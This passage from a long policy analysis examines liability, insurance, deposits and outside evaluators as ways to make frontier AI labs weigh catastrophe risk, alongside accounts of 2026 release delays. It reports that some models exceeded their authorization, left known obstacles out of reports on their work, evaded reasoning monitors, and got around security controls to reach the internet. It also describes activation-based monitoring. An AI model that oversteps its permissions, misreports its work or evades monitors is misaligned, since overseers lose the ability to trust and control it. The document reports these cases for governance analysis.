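A testing duty reduces flexibility because the regulator has to choose the tests. Labs will have a reason to lobby for easy tests, and a written list of tests becomes outdated quickly when new models can recognize old ones.

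Kierans and colleagues argue that good records can help a careful company by showing that it took reasonable precautions. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that thorough documentation reduces nuclear operators' liability and helps them get insurance. This gives a lab an incentive to keep records when its tests show that its model is safe, but it does not help a lab whose records show that it released a model despite a warning.

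### Outside evaluators inside the labs

A lab cannot so easily avoid learning about risks if independent investigators work in its offices. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The fourth break-in was discovered partly because Anthropic was preparing records for METR, which suggests that an outsider's questions can improve a lab's own search.

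Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public without revealing the contents. SecureBio, which reviews the risk of biological and chemical weapons, has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

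METR cannot see customer data, the design of the models or legally privileged information. A lab could therefore keep its most worrying investigations from METR by asking its lawyers to supervise them, as companies do after cyberattacks. Lawyers need some confidentiality to advise a company honestly, but a rule could require the lab to give evaluators the raw test results, whoever commissioned the test.

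The labs also choose their evaluators and can end the arrangement, so an evaluator that depends on access has a reason to soften its criticism. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic's position had softened by October 8. Anthropic disputes that this description fits all its discussions, and OpenAI says it does not seek to approve the full text of reports. A regulator could make evaluators less dependent by assigning them to labs and paying them from a common fund, but it would choose them less expertly than the labs do.

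To protect trade secrets, the negotiators also considered barring evaluators from working inside more than one lab at a time. That would make leaks less likely, but it would also make it harder for evaluators to compare labs' risk estimates and tell the most optimistic lab that its estimate was far below the others.

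## Insurance and deposits paid before release

If a lab had to buy insurance before releasing a model, the price would depend on the insurer's estimate of the danger. A lab that underestimated the risk could ignore an outside evaluator's warning, but it would have to pay the insurer's price to release the model. The insurance would also provide money for victims even if the lab went bankrupt. Payment in advance could therefore address both over-optimism and limited assets, if insurers are willing to sell enough cover.

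### What a premium does to the decision to wait

Suppose an insurer puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, while the lab in the running example puts it at 0.2%. Without insurance, the lab would release immediately even if it could pay the whole $1 trillion. Now suppose the law requires the lab to insure the full amount, and the insurer charges only what it expects to pay out. The premium is $10 billion if the lab releases now and about $5 billion if it waits and the model passes the test. The lab still thinks the insurer is wrong, but by its own estimate releasing now is worth −$0.02 billion and waiting is worth nearly $3 billion, so it waits.

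If the market can cover only $20 billion, the premium is $0.2 billion now and $0.1 billion after the test. Waiting saves the lab $0.1 billion and costs it almost $2 billion in profit, so the premium no longer gives it enough reason to wait. The cover would have to reach about $400 billion for the saving to match the lost profit. An uninsured lab that agreed with the insurer about the risk would need to have roughly the same amount at stake. Insurance replaces the lab's estimate of the risk with the insurer's, but it does not reduce the sum that someone has to put up.

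Insurers usually charge more than the expected loss when they cannot measure a risk well. Trout reports, from conversations with insurers, that cover of a few hundred million dollars for AI catastrophes might cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit. If an insurer charged 10% for $20 billion of cover and halved the price for a model that passed the test, the lab would save $1 billion by waiting. That would pay for five weeks of delay, half the time the lab needs.

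The premium also depends on the law, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), in which researchers comment on a California policy report, warns that insurance "likely will not work without liability". If victims had a 30% chance of winning in court, full cover would cost $3 billion now and $1.5 billion after the test. Waiting would save the lab $1.5 billion, less than the delay costs, so it would release now.

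### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance can also make a lab less careful. Without insurance, a lab that could pay $1 trillion and agreed that the risk was 1% would wait. If it bought full cover for a flat $5 billion, due whether or not it waited, releasing now would be worth $4.9 billion to the lab, compared with $2.92 billion for waiting, so it would release and the insurer would bear the extra risk.

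Trout's 2025 article examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI, and so has a professional interest in the answer. Trout writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that the research was complete before Trout joined the company, and that the company did not fund it.

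Insurers can audit their customers, require safety standards, charge careful customers less, and make customers pay the first part of any loss. Trout argues that these methods help most where companies were already taking too little care because of competition, overconfidence or limited assets. This description fits rare disasters that hurt outsiders better than it fits faulty products, whose buyers can punish the seller themselves. Studies of pollution insurance support this distinction. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made companies more careless, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

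Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Insurers that specialize in one industry tend to prevent more losses, as do mutuals, which are owned by their customers. An insurer without competitors also has more reason to pay for safety research, because no rival can undercut it to win the customers it has made safer. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the insurance that nuclear plants must carry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find.

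A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm, by helping its customers avoid blame. Trout therefore wants strict liability for AI catastrophes, which would leave less room to dispute blame. In the 1910s American states made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery would have accounted for some of the fall.

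### What went wrong with cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will make AI companies safer, because cyber insurers had more than two decades to improve computer security and largely failed.

Cyber insurers began with little data, since most companies did not have to report attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. Insurers judged customers' security with long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and avoided stricter checks for fear of losing business to competitors. Most set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security saved little on premiums.

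Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved. Insurers employ few people who could audit a frontier model, and experts disagree on which safeguards work. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

A premium that did not depend on safety would not reward a lab for waiting. In the running example, a lab that owed $10 billion whether or not it ran the test would shelve the model. Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to judge individual labs, but argues that even crude prices would discourage reckless expansion. This is true if the premium is large compared with the profit, but a crude premium of $0.2 billion would not change the lab's decision.

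Trout also thinks cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, and many require measures such as two-factor authentication. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims. This suggests that they priced the total risk well, but it doesn't show that their customers were careful.

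Trout's best evidence that insurers judge risk well comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the latest government report put it at once in 20,000. Trout judges that the insurers' figure was about right, to within a factor of ten. But reactors run for decades, and a lab may replace its AI model within a year. Insurers have also done badly with dangers they had not considered. The September 11 attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism or sharply limited their coverage.

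Both sides want labs to report incidents, which would give insurers data. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with reporting and leave liability for later, whereas Trout wants reporting and liability together.

### Insurers back away from AI

Some insurers are trying to limit their coverage of AI harm, even as researchers debate how insurance could make AI safer. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, produced three clauses that exclude generative AI harm from general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims such as injury and property damage. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) also describes an "absolute" exclusion by the insurer W. R. Berkley for policies that protect directors and professionals. S&P Global reports that AIG and Great American have also sought regulators' approval to limit their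 AI liability.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show that the insurer has used it. In July Verisk did not know how many insurers had adopted its exclusion clauses, and a lawyer who follows the market told Insurance Journal that some insurers might charge extra to cover AI instead of excluding it.

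These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A hospital that can no longer insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes may buy less AI or ask the developer to promise compensation, which would move some of the cost back to the developer. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing disclosed promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. The company's insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

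Labs can buy little insurance against risks specific to AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover against errors by AI models. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the largest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic told investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). The $20 billion in the example is therefore a high figure. On a $50 million policy, an insurer that put the risk at 1% would cut its premium by $250,000 after the test.

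A shortage of insurance can hold up an industry only if someone requires cover. After September 11, major construction projects and airlines struggled because lenders often required terrorism insurance. Nobody requires a lab to have catastrophe insurance before it releases a model. Some proposals to expand AI insurance are also meant to speed AI up. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants insurance to be "an accelerator, not a brake".

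### One insurer for the leading labs

Trout would make catastrophe insurance compulsory for only a few frontier developers. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and the policy could not exclude, for example, biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial strength rating.

Trout contrasts this with a broad rule requiring many AI businesses to each carry about $100 million in insurance for all kinds of harm. Insurers would sell such policies, but would exclude catastrophes if they could, and would wait for claims instead of studying the danger.

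A lab could not insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. A captive would give them no independent estimate of the risk, and smaller labs would have to buy scarce cover on the open market.

Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to sell much more than $500 million of cover. The government would therefore encourage labs to form a mutual insurer, which could return any surplus to its members and borrow their engineers. If the labs failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

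Having a single insurer would also make it harder for labs to shop around for a low risk estimate. If five insurers estimated the risk independently, a lab could buy from the one with the lowest estimate. In the running example, a lab with full cover releases now if its insurer puts the risk below about 0.4%. If the insurers' estimates varied as much as the labs' did in the last section, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of the five estimates was below that threshold.

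However, an insurer with only $2 billion at stake has little reason to demand a long delay. At a risk of 1%, it expects to lose $20 million if the lab releases now and $10 million if the lab waits. The delay saves the insurer an expected $10 million but costs the lab almost $2 billion, so the lab could easily pay the insurer to drop the demand. Such an insurer would be more likely to insist on cheap precautions. Trout's example is protection against prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks a model into obeying an attacker.

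A mutual insurer might care more, because its members would suffer together if one lab's disaster turned the public against AI. If four other labs would each lose $100 billion in value, halving a 1% risk would be worth $2 billion to them, about what the delay costs. But they would also gain customers while their competitor waited, and might demand delay for that reason alone. Trout notes that American law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but not from claims of boycott, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a rival.

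### The state as a paid insurer

Governments already insure disasters informally, by helping victims and rescuing important industries. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that they charge for it. A developer would pay a fee for every training run above a certain amount of computing power, and the government would cover the damage from disasters. No government could pay after an extinction, but the fee would still discourage risk-taking, as a tax would.

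The government would set the fee using a survey of experts, including the developers. Labs would be tempted to understate the danger, so Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method by the psychologist Drazen Prelec. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted earn a larger payment. In theory, honest answers earn the most if most of the other experts are honest, so Trout would make sure a large majority of the experts were independent. The government could also ignore a lab's own answers when setting that lab's fee.

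The fees would help pay for safety research, and projects that several developers support would get more public money. Under the matching formula Trout recommends, if four labs each gave a project $1 million, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. A single lab that gave $4 million would get no match.

A fee on training would cover models that a lab keeps for internal use, which a charge on release would miss. But it wouldn't give the lab a reason to delay release, because a lab that had already paid a $10 billion fee would save nothing by waiting for a test. The government could refund half the fee if the model passed the test before anyone used it. The lab would then get back $5 billion and lose about $2 billion from the delay.

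### Nuclear plants and rocket launches

The United States has shared catastrophic risk with private companies before, usually to speed up a technology. In the 1950s, Westinghouse and General Electric told Congress that they would not risk entering nuclear power without protection from lawsuits. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant operators to buy all the insurance the market would sell, which was $60 million at the time, and added $500 million of government coverage. The act capped total claims from an accident at the combined $560 million. A government study that year had estimated that a bad accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, so the industry and the government together would pay about 8% of that amount.

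Fear of bankruptcy can delay a dangerous technology, as it did with nuclear power. But nuclear power was a small part of the business of the companies involved, so they lost little by waiting. A frontier AI lab has few other products to sell while it waits.

Congress later replaced most of the government's coverage with money from the industry. Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at roughly $190 billion. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

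The operators' contributions give each a reason to worry about the others' plants, as Friedman's shared liability would for AI labs. Trout credits insurers with part of a more than tenfold fall in serious safety incidents at American plants. Government inspectors were also at work throughout this period, so the insurers' effect is hard to measure. The government's fee cannot explain much of the fall because, as Trout notes, the fee depended only on a plant's power and did not reward operators for running the plant safely.

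Space launches have followed a similar arrangement since 1988. Before each licensed launch, the Federal Aviation Administration estimates the largest loss that outsiders could suffer with a probability of at least one in 10 million. The company must insure itself for that amount, up to $500 million. The government promises to cover roughly the next $4 billion, if Congress provides the money. No claim has been large enough to need government money.

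The one-in-10-million standard would require the lab in the example to have cover for the full $1 trillion, since its 1% risk is 100,000 times the standard. But the $500 million limit would remove nearly all the effect, because the test would then save the lab only about $2.5 million in premiums, enough to pay for about two hours of delay.

### Oil wells in Texas

The closest test of a deposit requirement comes from Texas, where oil and gas companies sometimes went bankrupt and left the state to plug their abandoned wells. From 2001, every operator had to provide a bond, either by depositing money that the state returned once the company had finished safely or by paying an insurer to guarantee the sum. The amount was $25,000 for a company with up to 10 wells and $250,000 for one with 100 or more.

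Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the bond requirement. Companies had to comply when they renewed their annual licenses, and the renewal dates fell more or less at random throughout the year, so he could compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not yet.

An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower (2015), *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, found that the rule immediately drove about 6% of producers out of business, almost 70% more than usual. Those producers were mostly small and tended to have worse environmental records. Oil production fell by about 4% among the smallest 80% of the remaining companies and did not change among the largest 20%. Far fewer companies left wells unplugged, and well blowouts became less common.

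The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often after the change, while large drillers' violations stayed about the same. Some of the improvement came from the worst companies leaving and some from the rest behaving better. The article also reports that larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production.

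The bonds worked although they were too small to pay for the damage. In the 2015 fiscal year, bonds from bankrupt companies covered less than 16% of what the state spent on plugging wells, according to Environment Texas' *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020). This suggests that modest deposits on AI models could also work, but 16% of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be $160 billion. In the running example, a lab would still release immediately even if it stood to lose that sum after a catastrophe.

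An inspector can also see whether a company has plugged a well, and unplugged wells are common, so an operator that left one unplugged could expect to lose its money. A lab that released a dangerous model might keep its deposit for years, because nobody could tell that the model was dangerous.

### What a deposit deters

Tan's text ties the loss of the deposit to an uncertified release, while Tan's formula ties it to a catastrophe.

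The table shows how large each deposit must be to make the lab in the running example wait, assuming the lab has nothing else at stake and a certificate requires the future test.

| Lab's estimate of the risk | Deposit lost on any uncertified release | Deposit lost only after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 billion | $396 billion |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $2 trillion |
| 0.05% | $2 billion | $8 trillion |

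A lab that releases without a certificate is sure to lose the first kind of deposit, so its opinion of the danger hardly matters. The deposit only has to exceed the profit the lab would lose by waiting. In Tan's race, a $10 billion deposit would match the planner's threshold, but only because a lab is sure to forfeit it by releasing without a certificate. If the lab lost the same deposit only after a catastrophe, the smallest prize that justifies going first would rise from $1.01 billion to just $1.11 billion.

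The deposit tied to a catastrophe is also expensive to hold. If a lab could earn five percentage points more by investing the money elsewhere, a $396 billion deposit would cost it about $20 billion a year, twice the profit from the model. The lab would be more likely to shelve the model than to wait for a test. A $2 billion deposit would cost only about $100 million a year.

However, a lab that gets its deposit back on certification has no further reason to care about the danger. It would be satisfied with a test that caught only 10% of dangerous models, as would a lab that avoids liability under a negligence rule by waiting. A deposit tied to a catastrophe gives the lab a continuing reason to reduce the remaining risk. A regulator could combine a small deposit for uncertified releases with strict liability for any harm a certified model causes.

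Tan suggests that labs could put up the money through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. An escrow account holds the lab's own money. With a catastrophe bond, investors provide the money and earn interest, but lose the money if a stated event happens. Bonds suit events that the borrower cannot control, such as earthquakes. Few investors would buy a bond if the lab could make them lose their money by skipping a certificate, so Tan's rule needs escrow.

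For a lab that could certainly pay, a $2 billion fine would have the same effect as a deposit of the same size. With a deposit, the regulator already has the money, which matters if the lab is close to bankruptcy or ready to fight a fine in court for years.

### Who issues the certificate

A deposit tied to certification moves the hardest decision from the lab to the certifier. No lab has to wait if the certifier accepts tests that exist today, but requiring a test that nobody has invented would effectively ban release by any lab whose profit is smaller than the deposit. Tan writes that neither escrow accounts nor catastrophe bonds can work without observable, auditable certification, and suggests independent audits and interpretability requirements. The interpretability tools of 2026 cannot certify that a model is free of dangerous goals, so a certifier could honestly state only which tests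 a model had passed, not that it was safe.

Labs should not choose and pay the certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. A government agency faces different pressures, because the public will blame it for a disaster it allowed but will rarely notice the medicines or other benefits that a needless delay postponed.

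An insurer that certifies a dangerous model risks its own money. American property insurers funded early safety standards and certification for electrical equipment because faulty wiring burned down buildings they had insured. This worked because fires were frequent and insurers paid for most of the damage. An AI insurer whose losses were capped at $2 billion would have a much weaker reason to be strict about a model that could cause $1 trillion in damage.

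### Leaving the country, or the market

A lab might avoid a charge by moving abroad. Suppose half of its $10 billion in earnings would come from customers in the country that imposes the rule, and no other country charges anything. If the lab gives up those customers and releases elsewhere immediately, it expects to earn $4.95 billion. Under a $2 billion deposit rule, it expects to earn $7.92 billion by staying and waiting for the certificate, so it stays. If it has to buy full insurance for $5 billion after the test, it expects to earn $2.92 billion by staying, so it leaves. The lab's departure would do little to protect the country, because an engineered virus or an escaped AI system could still cross the border.

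The rule therefore has to cover any developer with customers in the country, wherever the company is based. Shipping poses a similar problem, because an owner can easily register a ship in another country. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires larger ships that use American waters to prove they can pay for a spill, wherever they are registered. When the rule took effect in 1994, the main shipping insurers refused to provide the guarantees, and people feared that tankers would stop coming. New insurers provided them, and the oil kept arriving. But the law limited how much most shipowners could owe, which made the guarantees easier to sell.

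A rule about customers would not cover a lab that used its best model only internally, or a foreign developer that published its model's weights for anyone to download. To cover them, a government would need agreements with other countries and charges on training or internal use within its borders. Charges based on where a lab's data centers are would be harder to avoid than charges based on its legal headquarters, which it can move much faster.

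Compulsory insurance would also keep some labs out of the market. If premiums were 6% to 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That is about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but more than the yearly revenue of Cohere, a smaller developer, when Trout compared AI companies in 2025. Trout would apply the rule only to frontier developers and might let smaller ones carry less cover. If small labs could release equally dangerous models, that exemption would leave the gap that Texas closed in 2001.

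Large companies can also exploit lighter rules for small ones. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized* (2026) describes a study of four states, including Texas, in which large companies transferred their least valuable wells to smaller, less profitable ones. The transfers were associated with greater environmental risk. A lab could likewise license a model to a thinly funded partner and let the partner release it, unless the duty to insure stayed with the lab that trained it.

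## Releases that were held back

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld several models in 2026, although no law required labs to buy catastrophe insurance or post a deposit. The government forced or requested some of these delays, and the labs chose others. The usual worry was hacking, which labs can test for directly. Neither lab was waiting for an interpretability tool that could certify a model's goals.

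### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, and that this was the first time it had published one without selling the model. Under an arrangement called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let only vetted partners, such as Amazon Web Services, use the model, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

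Anthropic said it was waiting for better safeguards to detect and block Mythos's most dangerous output, and that it planned to refine them on a less risky Opus model first, according to a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI. In June it released a safer version of Mythos to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

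*Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical newsletter post from Tech Trenches, reports Amodei's later account that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and, by doing so, probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

In the running example, a four-month delay costs a third of the profit. The lab would accept that only if it had about $660 billion at stake, which is more than the $380 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in February. But a serious cyberattack is more likely and less damaging than the catastrophe in the example. Suppose immediate release carried a 20% chance of a $50 billion attack, and the new safeguards would halve that chance. The delay would then be profitable if an attack would cost the owners more than about $27 billion in damages and lost share value, or 7% of Anthropic's valuation. Existing incentives could plausibly justify a delay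 of this kind, and making the owners bear a larger share of the cost might only have lengthened it.

Interpretability played a supporting part. Anthropic audited Mythos Preview with natural language autoencoders, but restricted it because of its hacking ability. hugobowne notes in *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the model card, that the vetted partners' use of the model was monitored for misuse with probes, which are small detectors that read a model's activations. The probes did not block the partners.

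### The export-control order in June

On June 12, less than two weeks after the public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreigner access to them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees and calls the step unprecedented.

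Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the US government was worried about misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. After about two weeks, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

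The 19-day delay would cost the lab in the running example about $0.5 billion. A larger cost share would probably not have led Anthropic to withdraw the models on its own, because it had just decided they were safe enough to release. The government disagreed, and an order applies whatever the lab believes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the delay made anyone safer.

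### OpenAI's Astra models

On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities first published in 2023, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had disclosed the delay voluntarily.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned training run and stopped internal work that did not meet new security rules.

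Interpretability was part of the new safeguards. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If an alarm suggests a serious breach, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. The detectors look for bad behavior as it happens, so they do not show that a model is safe to release.

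GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, at first for a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. The lab in the running example would accept a four-week delay if its cost share were about 15%, or $150 billion at stake. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion by November, so its owners had more than $150 billion to lose.

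In late September OpenAI also withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorization or how it reported on its own work. OpenAI never released that version, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 instead.

Some problems remained after the extra seven weeks. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

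### Attacks on encryption

A lab can also withhold what a model has discovered. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic disclosed on November 30 that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major encryption standards. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research.

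In a joint statement on December 5, the two companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They had told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

A lab that published an attack on encryption would probably owe little for the thefts that other people committed with it, so its share of the cost might be close to zero. But it also loses little by keeping the attack secret, since it was not planning to sell it. Publication is irreversible, while a lab that keeps the attack secret can still publish it after engineers repair the standards. However, someone else may find the same weakness first. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer, argued in December for careful disclosure without slowing the research, because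 no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside a few labs.

### Models that staff think are unsafe to release

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. One researcher warned that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

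Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that it will never release the models it held back. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still releasing other models that week. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic is withholding some newer models from general release until its misuse detectors improve.

A lab that withholds such a model gives up sales but keeps a powerful research tool. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A larger charge on release would make labs more likely to withhold these models, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

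### What continued inside the labs

Delaying a release reduces the risk of loss of control only if the lab also limits its own use of the model or uses the time to improve its safeguards.

| Delay | What the lab stopped | What continued inside |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, February to June | General release | Wide use by staff |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 12 to July 1 | Customers' access, and foreign employees' access | Possible use by American staff, which the order did not restrict |
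| GPT-6 Astra, August | Release, some training, and work that broke new security rules | Work that met the rules |
| Anthropic's next model, November to January | Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI's August slowdown addressed internal danger most directly, because it covered training and testing. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview reduced the risk of misuse by giving software companies time to repair their systems, but it did much less about loss of control.

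A developer may hold back a model's release but use it internally without delay. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an experimental model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic had no plan to release it, but staff used it heavily for coding, agentic tasks, and generating data. In the same August report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements.

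### Promises to pause

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. It removed the promise on February 24, 2026, the same month it began holding back Mythos. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, reports that the new version sets nonbinding safety goals and provides for regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. The new version also lists some safeguards that Anthropic thinks would keep the risk low if the whole industry adopted them.

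According to the policy, the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The newsletter Memorandum reports that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. Under that condition, a lab in second place would never have to pause, however dangerous its model was. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI nonetheless slowed its work on Astra in August.

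Breaking such a promise costs a lab little directly. In the running example, the lab would lose $1.98 billion by waiting for the test, so its promise to wait is credible only if breaking it would cost more than that. Anthropic rewrote its promise before it had to act on it, and the change did not drive away investors. A funding round shortly before June valued the company at close to $1 trillion, according to Scientific American.

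A promise can still affect recruitment. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many candidates join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If responsible practices attract candidates as strongly as he believes, a lab that broke its promises would lose researchers to its rivals.

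The law does little to hold developers to these policies. thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53, so changing its own policy need not break the promises it made under the law. Tech Trenches gives more weight to what Anthropic told investors before its share sale, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

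### Why one lab's restraint may not last

A lab that holds back can lose business to one that does not. In early 2026 the Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, while Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. One analyst told Axios that this would probably help Anthropic reach AGI first.

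In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one got around security controls and reached the internet. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position and that it wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

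The problem in Gan's model is that rivals slow down only a little when one lab does. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in June Anthropic itself argued that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to agree.

Developers can delay a release for longer when their lead is not yet worth much. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe such a new technology was. Anthropic had no established business to lose then, whereas a six-month delay in 2026 would cost it billions of dollars in sales.

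### The White House accord

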